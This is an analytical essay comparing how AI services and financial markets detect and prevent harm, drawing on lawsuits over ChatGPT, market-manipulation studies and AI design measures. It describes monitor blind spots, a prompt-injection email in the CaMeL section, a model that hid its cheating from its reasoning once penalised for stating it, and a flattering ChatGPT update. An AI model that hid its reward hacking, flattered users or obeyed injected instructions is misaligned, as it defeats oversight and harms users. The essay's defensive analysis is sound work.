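The most direct way to find what a monitor misses is to audit a random sample of unflagged conversations, but this takes a great deal of reading when violations are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90 percent of them, it misses one harmful conversation in every million. Staff would have to read about ten million conversations to find ten misses.

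If auditors read *n* randomly chosen conversations and find no violations, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 30,000 conversations, that limit is about one in 10,000. An audit of this size can show that a monitor is missing a common kind of abuse, but it is too small to measure how often a rare kind occurs.

A company with a two-stage system could concentrate its audit on conversations that the first classifier flagged and the stronger second one cleared. In Anthropic's two-stage design, these would be about a tenth of the traffic. If they include most of the missed violations, the audit would require about a tenth as much reading. A model could do some of that reading, but it might miss the same violations as the monitor.

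Developers can also plant test cases in live traffic. If they insert 200 harmful requests and the monitor flags 190, the estimated detection rate for requests of that kind is 95 percent, with a confidence interval of about 91 to 97 percent. Unlike an offline test, this method would show whether the monitor is switched on in every product and whether staff respond to its alerts. It can't show how well the monitor detects misuse that nobody thought to plant.

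Detection-controlled estimation could work better for AI than for markets. Economists must find instruments in old data, but a developer can create an instrument for detection by running a stricter monitor on randomly chosen conversations without telling users which ones. Suppose the ordinary monitor leads to 100 confirmed violations and the stricter one to 150 in the same number of conversations. Then the ordinary monitor misses at least a third. The true share could be much higher, because neither count includes violations that both monitors miss. To estimate those, the developer would need people to read a group of conversations almost completely.

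Reports from outside the company could help developers find what their monitors miss. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Position* (2024), propose that governments collect data on how people use AI and connect it with data on incidents and their effects. For example, a fraud victim's report could lead a developer to a chatbot conversation that its monitor never flagged, without anyone having to read millions of transcripts. But victims often don't know that a criminal used AI, or which model it was.

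No developer seems to have published an estimate of its catch rate in real use by any of these methods.

### Advantages over market surveillance

A financial regulator sees a trade but usually not the conversation that led to it, whereas an AI service can record the request, the answer, every action and sometimes the reasoning in one place. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes a log that is hard to falsify. Each entry carries a code computed from that entry and the code before it, so changing one entry invalidates every later code. With good logs, a developer who improves a monitor in June can run it on conversations from March and find what the old one missed. This doesn't work for customers whose contracts forbid keeping their data.

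An AI service can also check every action before it takes effect. An agent can send an email or delete a file only through a request to the surrounding software, which Ng and colleagues call the harness. They want the harness to check every such request. It can block a payment above a set limit, for example, regardless of the model's reasoning.

Many agent products still make little use of the harness. Ng and colleagues found that only two of the twelve agent systems they examined documented a requirement for hard evidence, such as a passed test, before accepting an agent's claim to have finished a task. They argue that safety should depend on checks of this kind and not on the model's training. OpenAI, by contrast, calls the model's own alignment the main way to avoid harm from misaligned behaviour, and monitoring an additional layer of protection.

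Monitoring's greatest advantage is that it can block an answer before anyone reads it. Blocking is practical only when false alarms are rare, because each one interrupts someone's legitimate work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent, a service with 10 million conversations a day would wrongly block 5,000 of them. If a monitor flagged 5 percent, blocking them all would stop half a million conversations, so its developer would have to send the alerts to a further check or to human reviewers instead.

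## What happens after an AI monitor raises an alert

When a monitor doesn't block an answer itself, its alert goes to a person, who decides what it means and how to respond. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for ChatGPT users who seem to be planning violence. Classifiers and other automated tools flag the conversation. Trained reviewers read it together with the user's other activity, then dismiss the alert, ban the user or pass the case on. A limited number of cases get a longer investigation, which rates the risk against set criteria. If OpenAI sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police.

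Every step takes time. Counting from the first sign of danger, an alert can prevent the harm only if

time to flag + time to review + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm

The time available to respond before harm occurs may be a second when an AI agent is deleting a file and many months when a person is planning an attack. Even a quick response fails if it doesn't stop the person from carrying out the attack.

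### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools flagged the ChatGPT account of a young woman in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had been describing scenarios of gun violence. According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police. The company's leadership decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

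On 10 February 2026, according to the authorities, the same woman killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a local school, and then herself. She also injured around two dozen people.

OpenAI gave its reasons in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers had considered both a ban and a referral to the police. At the time, they saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral.

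Who made that decision is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on 30 complaints filed in September 2026 by people who were at the school. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called this false. He said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. On either account, the employees most worried by the conversations could recommend calling the police but apparently couldn't make the call themselves.

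After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, and O'Leary acknowledges that OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return failed to spot it. The company found the account only after the police had released her name. A ban also stops the company from monitoring someone it has just judged to be dangerous, unless it can recognise them when they return.

A catch rate that counts bans would include this case as a success. An AI service's catch rate is therefore weak evidence of prevented harm unless it counts only actions that could have prevented the harm.

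It is uncertain whether a call to the police would have prevented the killings. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, claims that a single phone call could have done so (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). But the local police already knew that the woman was unstable. They had been to the family's home after she started a fire while on drugs, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). A report about gun violence might have led them to treat her case as urgent, or they might have just filed it with the others. It is also hard for outsiders to judge how clear the warning was, because the province's attorney general says that OpenAI has refused to hand over the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

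### When to tell the police

OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now allow for users who may be about to carry out an attack even though they never mention its target, means or timing. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account to the police. The company also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds in its automated tools. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

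At least some of the new rules may predate the attack. The letter is dated 26 February 2026, 16 days after the killings, and according to it, the work with outside experts began "several months" earlier. When a company loosens its criteria, it can apply them to accounts it has already banned, just as it can run an improved classifier on old conversations. There is no mention of such a review in the letter. If OpenAI had done one before the attack, it might have found this account in time to report it.

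However, there is a serious case against reporting more people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, and many of them tell it things they would tell nobody else. As an invented example at that scale, suppose 100,000 users a year write about violence in a way that worries a reviewer, and 20 of them will go on to attack someone. If the company reports all 100,000, the police get 5,000 reports for each future attacker. If a stricter rule produces 1,000 reports that include ten of the attackers, the police get 100 reports for each of those ten. They might have time to look into that many, but the other ten attackers go unreported.

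Most of the people behind those reports would be harmless. Some are writing thrillers, and some are angry and will calm down. A visit from armed officers can be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis, and in some countries the police themselves are a threat to users. If people learn that a chatbot may report them, they may stop telling it about violent thoughts, and then neither the chatbot nor a reviewer can steer them towards help.

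These are good arguments against a low threshold for everyone, but they are weaker for the June 2025 account. OpenAI's staff had already read the conversations, so that part of the intrusion had happened. OpenAI still had to decide whether to report one case that several trained people found alarming.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the problem is letting companies decide for themselves whether to report violent threats instead of requiring them to. A legal duty would settle who has to act. It would probably also produce many more false reports, since a company that is penalized for unreported threats but not for mistaken reports will report whenever it is in doubt.

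Courts can sometimes decide instead. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI had suspended the man's account the day before, which is when the company says it first learned of the situation. Her lawyer says that the company had refused to act for months. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the chat logs, which the lawyer says took less than one business day. But victims can go to court only if they already know about the danger.

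### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, 2025) alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT refuses requests for the text of copyrighted books.

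These are one side's claims. The complaint presents the scores as ones OpenAI's systems recorded in real time, but the passage about them doesn't explain how the lawyers obtained them. If someone ran the messages through OpenAI's moderation tool afterwards, the scores would show what the tool could detect, but not that OpenAI had an alert and ignored it.

If the numbers are right, the pattern was much clearer than any single message. A score just above 50 percent is nearly a coin toss, but if the scores are accurate probabilities, one would expect at least 90 of the 181 messages to be about self-harm. A rule that sends a user's conversations to a reviewer after, say, ten flagged messages in a week would have done so by April at the latest. Judging each message separately can also miss immediate danger. According to the complaint, the last image he uploaded, hours before his death, received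 a score of zero for self-harm, though the earlier conversations made its meaning clear.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the parents sued, suggests that no person reviewed such alerts. It describes human review for users who plan to harm others but mentions none for users at risk of harming themselves. It also says that OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The remaining safeguards were automatic. The model was supposed to offer helplines, and classifiers were supposed to block answers that went against its safety training. OpenAI conceded that the classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and that the model's safety training could weaken over a long conversation. The complaint cites a test consistent with this weakening, in which GPT-4o, the model Raine used, scored 100 percent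 on single requests for self-harm instructions but 73.5 percent in longer exchanges.

In its answer to the court in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to contact a crisis line or someone he trusted, that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that he had written that people around him ignored his cries for help. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family's original complaint quoted his chats selectively. OpenAI submitted the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

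OpenAI's count of 100 referrals and the family's count of 377 flags could both be correct. Giving someone a helpline number is a response to an alert, and it may be the right one for many people, but it depends on the person in danger acting on it. After dozens of such messages have had no effect, it would be reasonable to try something else, such as involving another person.

No trial has tested these claims. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. In August another judge appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither order decided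 the facts of any case.

OpenAI has meanwhile arranged for some alerts about self-harm to reach someone close to the user. Since the autumn of 2025, parents who link their account to their child's can get a notification if reviewers see signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar feature for adults, who can name a friend or relative in advance. If the automated tools detect a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person. A human reviewer then decides whether to do so, and OpenAI aims to finish this review in less than an hour. A contact who is notified learns that self-harm came up in a worrying way but doesn't see the conversation.

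This is a sensible answer to the privacy objection, because the user picks the person and the message reveals little. But an hour may still be too long in an emergency, particularly if the contact is asleep, and the feature doesn't help people who never set it up. OpenAI has also changed the model so that it carries short safety summaries from one conversation to the next. OpenAI reports that these summaries improved the model's safe responses by 39 percent in tests on suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent in tests on harm to others. These are relative improvements, so we can't tell from them how many unsafe answers remain.

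### Alerts that led to a correction

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that led ChatGPT to flatter users, agree with their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI described the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It finished the release on Friday, 25 April. Over the weekend, staff watched user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday they had concluded that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

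Monitoring worked as well as it can here, and the remedy was to withdraw the flawed model rather than to catch flattering answers one by one. But some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because it had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and users in a trial liked the new version. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers' alert had less effect than the complaints a few days later, even though acting on it would only have delayed the release.

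(The Raine complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission was about this update, which came out two weeks after Adam Raine's death, so it is weak evidence about the version he used.)

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. By then, about a dozen outlets had published or republished nearly 100 articles under the journalists' names, and some of the Russian claims had spread far enough for officials to deny them. The bans couldn't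 undo this, but they made the campaigns harder to continue, and publishing the findings may have helped editors recognise the fake journalists. Government-backed operators can afford new accounts, so it is unclear how long the interruption will last.

An outside authority can make a company stop part of its service, as California did with Waymo's robotaxis. In November 2026, several of the cars drove into a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says there were no crashes or injuries. The cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Stopping is much easier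 when a company can, like Waymo, remove the part of the service that went wrong and keep the rest.

It was also Waymo's second freeway pause of the year. A pause prevents harm while it lasts, but the danger returns when service resumes unless the company has fixed the cause. Waymo ended the first pause too early unless the two had unrelated causes.

### What separates these cases

| Case | Warning | Response | Harm |
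|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | June 2025 | Ban the same month; police informed only after the attack | Eight people killed in February 2026 |
| Raine (as alleged) | December 2024 or earlier | Helpline messages; no conversation stopped | Death in April 2025 |
| Flattering update | Weekend of 26 April 2025 | New instructions on 27 April; old version back by about 29 April | Several days of flattery |
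| Influence campaigns | Before October 2026 | Bans, announced on 8 October | Nearly 100 articles and some widely shared false claims |
| Waymo | Before 11 November 2026 | Freeway ban, then a nationwide pause | No crashes or injuries, according to Waymo |

Slow detection wasn't the main problem in the two fatal cases. OpenAI had about eight months between banning the account and the attack in Tumbler Ridge and, according to the Raines, at least three months of rising alerts in their case. For comparison, the UK's financial regulator takes 80 days on average to assess a report of suspicious trading. A faster or more sensitive classifier would have added little to what OpenAI already knew about the Tumbler Ridge account.

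Authority to act better explains what happened after each alert. The staff who noticed the model's flattery worked for the company that controlled it, and California could order Waymo off the freeway without persuading anyone. In Tumbler Ridge, the people who had read the conversations needed someone else's approval to act. The Raine complaint describes alerts that no one was responsible for answering.

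It also matters whether the company has a remedy ready and can reverse it. OpenAI still had the old version of its model, and restoring it unnecessarily would have done little harm. Waymo can resume freeway rides at any time. A call to the police about an innocent person is much harder to undo, so a careful company will hesitate to make one. In June 2025, OpenAI's published options for dealing with a potentially violent user included few steps between a ban and a call to the police. Preparing milder measures in advance, as OpenAI later did for self-harm, lets reviewers act on weaker evidence.

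Five cases can't show how often alerts lead to the right action. Lawsuits expose failures, companies choose which successes to announce, and an attack that police prevented after a tip may never become public.

All five also developed over days or months, which left time for a person to step in, but AI agents often act too quickly for that. A reviewer with full authority to act would still have been too late if they had read an alert ten seconds after the Australian assistant cancelled the stranger's gym booking.

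## Removing the opportunity for harm through design

A trader can move a closing price in the last second of the day, which leaves surveillance staff almost no time to step in. Many exchanges have therefore changed how they calculate the closing price, so that a late order moves it less. Regulators and trading platforms have redesigned other products for similar reasons. Economists have studied some of these changes and shown how much a redesign can achieve and how it can go wrong.

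### Closing auctions

Until June 1998, the closing price on the Paris Bourse was the price of the day's last trade, so a single trade could set it. Hillion and Suominen (2004), in *The manipulation of closing prices*, examined every order in 40 leading French stocks from January to April 1995. More than 2.5 percent of all trades took place in the last minute of the day, ten times the average for a minute. Trading in that minute was also unusually expensive because the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Someone who only wanted to avoid holding shares overnight could have traded more cheaply two or three minutes earlier.

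Their explanation is that brokers were trying to look good. Suppose a stock closed at $100 yesterday, and today a broker sells a large block of it for a customer at $90. If the stock closes at $90 today, the customer will probably blame the market. If it closes at $100, she will blame the broker. So the broker has a reason to sell some of his own shares just before the close to push the price down. In Hillion and Suominen's model, customers know that brokers do this and take it into account. But a broker who stopped would look worse than he is, so the manipulation continues.

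Paris replaced the last trade with a closing call auction. The exchange stops ordinary trading for a few minutes, collects orders and then carries out as many as it can at a single price. This makes the price harder to move because more people are on the other side of the manipulator's order. If he buys y shares from N traders, the model gives

change in price = c × y / N

where c is larger for riskier shares and more cautious traders. Suppose m traders are in the market at any moment, and the exchange pauses trading for K periods so that the traders who would have arrived in that time gather for the auction. N then rises from m to (K + 1)m. Manipulation also pays less, so the broker's best order shrinks to

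(m + 2) / ((K + 1)m + 2)

of its former size. With ten traders and a pause of four periods, 50 traders take part. The broker's order shrinks by 77 percent, and each share he buys moves the price only a fifth as much, so the total distortion falls by 95 percent. Nobody has to catch him.

The 95 percent figure depends on the assumption that everyone who would have traded during the pause joins the auction. The pause also has a drawback, since nobody can trade while it lasts. Hillion and Suominen calculate that it should be longer for volatile and thinly traded stocks, though Paris used the same pause for all stocks. They cite evidence that abnormal price swings at the Paris close fell by 25 percent for the average stock. This fits their model, but it is weak evidence about manipulation, because an auction can also calm prices by making it easier for honest traders to find each other.

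The Madrid stock exchange first tried a fix that didn't interrupt trading. From March 1998, its closing price was the average price of the last 500 shares traded. Over the next month, trades in the last 15 seconds of the day fell by 15 percent, but the number of trades of exactly 500 shares in those 15 seconds rose from 318 to 598. Someone who bought exactly 500 shares at the last moment could still set the whole average, and anyone who knew the rule knew how many to buy. The exchange switched to a closing auction in 2000.

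### How Hong Kong's auction failed

An auction can also be easy to manipulate if its details are poorly designed. Hong Kong introduced one in May 2008. On 9 March 2009, two seconds before it closed, someone entered an order to sell 4.7 million shares in the bank HSBC, the largest company on the exchange. The price fell from HK$37 to HK$33, then opened at HK$37.25 the next morning. The exchange dropped the auction two weeks later.

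Suen and Wan (2010), in *Sniping to Manipulate Closing Prices in Call Auctions*, blame two features of the auction's design. The auction ended at a fixed time, so a large order in the final seconds left nobody time to respond. The price limits were also loose. During normal trading, an order for a HK$50 share had to be within about 2.4 percent of the market price, but in the auction it could be anywhere from a ninth of that price to nine times as much.

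The study compared trading in 39 large stocks during the ten months of the auction with trading in the years before and after. Sudden price jumps in the last five seconds were more common on expiry days for certain derivatives whose payout could depend on the closing price. On average, though, the auction worked well. Prices moved by 0.046 percent in the last five seconds, compared with 0.083 percent under the old method, and closing prices were more informative. The auction failed on the days when someone had a strong reason to attack it, which can't be seen in an average over all days.

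The exchange had copied the rules from its opening auction, which had run smoothly for more than six years. But far fewer contracts depend on the opening price, so hardly anyone had tried to manipulate it. Those six years showed only that the design was safe when nobody had much to gain from manipulating the price.

### Evidence from 45 exchanges

In *How should we ring the closing bell?*, Dyhrberg, Félez-Viñas and colleagues (2022) studied 45 exchanges that changed their closing methods during a 17-year period. They compared each exchange with others that made no change at the same time, and tried to correct for exchanges choosing auctions when they expect to benefit. To measure manipulation, they used an index that Comerton-Forde and Putniņš had built from their 184 prosecuted instances. The index scores a closing price on signs such as a late jump, a reversal the next day and heavy trading.

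A closing auction lowered the index by 8.2 percentage points, a fifth of its average. Limits on price movements, or an automatic extension of the auction when the price moved too far, lowered it by about another 9 points. Hong Kong lacked these protections. Allowing traders to cancel their orders raised the index by 4.1 points, although it also made price reversals smaller. Publishing the expected closing price during the auction raised the index too, probably because traders who don't want to reveal their plans stay away.

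These auctions made the market work better, although safety measures often make a product less useful. Two measures of trading costs fell by 16 and 44 percent, and the value of shares traded each day rose by about 13 percent. US and Canadian exchanges instead use facilities that collect closing orders alongside normal trading. These facilities didn't bring the same gains, seem to have raised costs, and did not reduce the signs of manipulation.

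The index averages about 41 percent, whereas Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimated that manipulators had interfered with about 1 percent of closing prices, so the index isn't a literal probability. An auction might also lower the index without preventing any manipulation, because the index rises with large price moves and wide spreads, and auctions reduce both even when nobody is manipulating prices.

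Prosecution reached about three in every 1,000 manipulated closing prices. If manipulation fell in proportion to the index, an auction would prevent about 200 in every 1,000. Even if the true effect were only a tenth of that, the auction would prevent about 20, which is more than prosecutors catch, though fear of prosecution also deters some people.

### Replacing LIBOR

LIBOR, once the world's most widely used interest rate benchmark, had a weakness that better rules could not fix. Each day, large banks estimated the rate at which they could borrow from one another, and these estimates determined the published rate, which affected interest payments on loans and derivatives around the world. *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks* (Duffie and Stein, 2015) describes two reasons for banks to misreport. A low estimate made a bank look healthy during the financial crisis, and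 a well-chosen estimate could make its trades more profitable. On a three-month contract covering $10 billion, a shift of a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000. In November 2005, a senior Barclays trader in New York told a colleague in London that they needed a one-month rate of 4.17 percent.

Duffie and Stein, who both helped lead official work on the reform, called a benchmark that is harder to manipulate the "first line of defense," though they thought tighter oversight might also do some good. Such a benchmark should be based on many real transactions, so that a false one has little influence and is easier to spot.

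Regulators first tried to repair LIBOR by tightening its governance and requiring banks to base their estimates on actual loans where there were any. But there were too few such loans, according to the committee that US authorities had set up to find an alternative (ARRC, 2023). Supervision could not fix this shortage, because banks had largely stopped lending to each other without security. Most submissions therefore still relied on judgement, and some banks wanted to leave the panel.

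In 2017 the committee chose SOFR, a rate based on overnight loans secured by US government debt, to replace dollar LIBOR. The last dollar LIBOR panel ended on 30 June 2023. ARRC's *Transition from LIBOR* reports that the lending behind SOFR regularly exceeds $1 trillion a day. Someone who arranged $1 billion of loans at a false rate would account for about a thousandth of that.

The change was expensive because it came so late. By then about $200 trillion of contracts used dollar LIBOR, ten times the annual output of the US economy. Replacing it took billions of dollars, millions of hours of work and an act of Congress. Unlike LIBOR, SOFR also leaves out the risk that a bank might fail, which makes it less useful to a bank that wants to insure itself against a rise in its own borrowing costs. But Duffie and Stein point out that many users had never needed a rate that included this risk and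 chose LIBOR because everyone else did.

The new rate did not end the manipulation that economists can detect. *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* examines banks' submissions from 2001 to 2012 and finds that the signs of manipulation disappeared for all banks after investigations began in 2010, 13 years before the last dollar panel ended. The study attributes this to the threat of large penalties and a damaged reputation.

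This is one of the best cases for enforcement, and it shows that a badly designed product can become much safer without being redesigned. But conditions for deterrence were unusually good. There were few suspects, each submitted its estimate under its own name every day, and the traders had put their requests in writing. The data also end two years after the investigations began, so they can't show how long the deterrent effect would have lasted. SOFR gives traders less to gain from manipulation, whether or not anyone is investigating.

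### Checks before a trade

A regulator can also leave the product as it is and require a check on every order. Some US brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without the broker checking them first. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires the broker's systems to block any order that would exceed a preset credit limit, has a clearly mistaken price or size, accidentally duplicates another order, or is for a security the customer isn't allowed to trade.

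The rule is good at preventing accidents if the broker sets up the controls properly. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the market while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and the SEC later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls. It is hard to estimate how many accidents the rule has prevented, because an order that never reaches the exchange does not appear in market data.

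The rule does little against insider trading because the check covers only the order, not the reason for it. Tyler Loudon bought his shares years after the rule took effect, and there was nothing wrong with the order itself.

To stop insiders before they trade, a platform has to know who they are. In June 2026 Kalshi announced that it would score new markets for their risk of insider trading and manipulation. The score is higher if, for example, one person's decision settles the outcome. In the riskiest markets, customers must give details of their employment before they can trade, and Kalshi bars those who probably have inside information. (It may also refuse to list some markets at all.)

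It isn't clear how strict Kalshi's employment rule is. Kalshi describes it as a way to screen out insiders before they trade, but Jamaica Gleaner's *Kalshi to collect employment info from customers trading in some high-risk markets* (2026) reports that the company will use the details only if it sees suspicious activity. If so, the rule mainly helps investigators after the trade. Kalshi also announced that new screening tools had blocked more than 100 potential insider trades, but those blocks date from the first quarter of 2026, before the rule existed, so they are not evidence that it works.

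The results of Kalshi's earlier checks on political insiders are mixed. Kalshi reported that its safeguards had flagged three candidates for betting on their own races. It fined them between about $540 and $6,230 and suspended them for five years. At least two had already placed their bets, so in those cases the safeguards detected the bets but did not prevent them. In May 2026 the company began comparing its customers with the campaign staff named in federal election records. NPR's *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races despite push to curb* reports that this blocked dozens of staffers, but at least one whose name was in the records still traded.

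The records also leave out most volunteers, pollsters, lawyers and subcontractors, and everyone's friends and relatives. An employment form also misses friends and relatives, such as Loudon, whose wife worked for BP.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

In AI, the closest thing to removing a hazard is to train a model without the dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in their 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text on dangerous biology out of the training data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers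 saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

This protection is especially valuable for open-weight models because every copy has it, including copies the developer can't monitor. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone included it in the prompt, so an agent that can search the web might find what its developer left out. The protection is strongest where the dangerous facts are hard to find and the model has no search tool.

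The main loss also falls outside "unrelated subjects". A model that knows little about dangerous viruses will be less helpful to people who develop vaccines against them. A developer can give vetted researchers a separate, unfiltered model, but then has to protect that model some other way.

### Training against harmful behaviour

Filtering works less well for behaviour such as lying, which a model can learn from almost any text about people, so developers try to train such behaviour away instead. The honesty training described earlier nearly halved the share of runs in which teams of agents traded on a merger tip, with little loss of general ability. This is a good result, but it is still far from removing the hazard.

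The result of such training depends on what the developer rewards. In an experiment reported in 2025, OpenAI penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it planned to cheat on coding tasks. The model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it. Something similar happened in Madrid, where a rule aimed at one visible sign of manipulation changed that sign more than it changed the manipulation itself. Penalising the cheating itself is safer, if the developer can detect it without reading the reasoning.

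### Narrower permissions

A developer can also assume that the model will sometimes do the wrong thing and limit what it can do. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in 2025, is a design of this kind against prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague the document mentioned in her last email, and someone has hidden an instruction in that email to send the document to a stranger. CaMeL divides the work:

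1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never reads the email.
2. Another model reads the email and picks out the name of the document. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks every action against a set of rules. A rule might forbid sending a private document to an address that came from an email.

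The hidden instruction may still affect the second model's output, but that model cannot act on it. On AgentDojo, a set of office and travel tasks for testing agents, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for an agent without this protection.

Losing seven percentage points is worthwhile for an agent with access to a company's bank account, but perhaps not for one that only looks up train times. The protection is also only as good as the rules, which someone has to write. If they are too strict, users will get many requests for approval. CaMeL doesn't prevent an email from misleading the model into writing a false summary, because a summary breaks no rule about where data may go.

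Such limits, like the market access rule, don't depend on anyone's intentions, so they can also prevent accidents such as the cancelled gym booking.

### Asking a person first

Some powers are too useful to remove. A calendar assistant has to be able to cancel events, but the developer can require the user's approval first. However, a user who gets 30 approval requests a day will learn to click "yes" automatically, and may approve a dangerous request because it looks much like the others.

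Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, propose a way to decide in advance when an agent may act alone, when it should reconsider and when a person should take over. Their software calculates a risk score as the agent works:

score = P × S / T, where P = 0.1 × e^(0.15n)

Here n is the number of times the agent has recently prompted the user. S rises when the user answers slowly, refuses or gives up, and T is the user's remaining trust, which starts at 1 and falls over time. In their example, an agent reminds a care home resident to take medication. She takes 15 seconds to respond instead of the expected five, and sometimes refuses. After two prompts the score is 0.27, and the agent continues. After five it is 0.56, just below the 0.6 at which the agent must switch to a more cautious approach. At a higher threshold, a human caregiver takes over.

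In 100 simulated runs, this approach nearly eliminated unnoticed failures, compared with a rate of 96 percent for a system that relied on sensors alone. It also detected risks about 17.5 times faster. But the tests included frozen sensors, so the sensor-only system was bound to do badly.

The results were less favourable when Almohammadi and colleagues applied the score to the recorded actions of seven language models in 208 scenarios from AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents. The score raised the refusal rate of only two models, both of which had already refused more than 80 percent of the tasks. One model's rate rose from 84.1 to 90.9 percent, so it let through about two fifths fewer harmful tasks. The researchers conclude that their method strengthens a model's safety training but can't replace it.

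One reason may be that the formula measures how the user is reacting, not how much damage the next action could do. For a user who has been prompted once, answers on time and has full trust in the agent, the score is about 0.06 whether the agent is about to dim the lights or delete every file on her computer. A separate signal detects surprising results, but only after the agent has acted. For irreversible actions, it makes more sense to base the rule on the action itself, so that deleting files always requires approval and dimming the lights never does.

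AI developers could also copy a method from stock exchanges. When a closing auction is about to produce an extreme price, some exchanges extend it by a few minutes so that other traders can respond. An AI service could likewise carry out small deletions immediately but hold large ones for an hour. This would inconvenience ordinary users very little, and unlike a confirmation prompt, it wouldn't depend on their reading a question at the right moment.

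### Dropping a feature

If none of these measures is good enough, the developer can remove the feature, as Waymo did when it stopped driverless freeway rides. This gives the most certain protection, but it also takes the feature away from the large majority of users who did no harm. When Hong Kong dropped its closing auction, it ended the last-second attacks on the auction but lost closing prices that had been more informative on most days. Based on evidence from the other exchanges, tight price limits and a random end time would probably have kept most of the benefit. Hong Kong had launched the auction without them, and by March 2009 the public no longer trusted it.

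### How design measures fail

A developer can only design against dangers that someone has thought of. Almohammadi and colleagues suggest workshops in which engineers ask how a system could do its job and still cause harm. The question is useful, but Hong Kong's exchange would probably have answered it by pointing to six years without trouble. The danger came from a new use of a familiar mechanism. AI models are more exposed to this than auctions, because people use the same model for thousands of purposes and connect it to tools its developer has never seen. Developers can pay testers to attack the system and look for the worst case, but there are far fewer testers than users.

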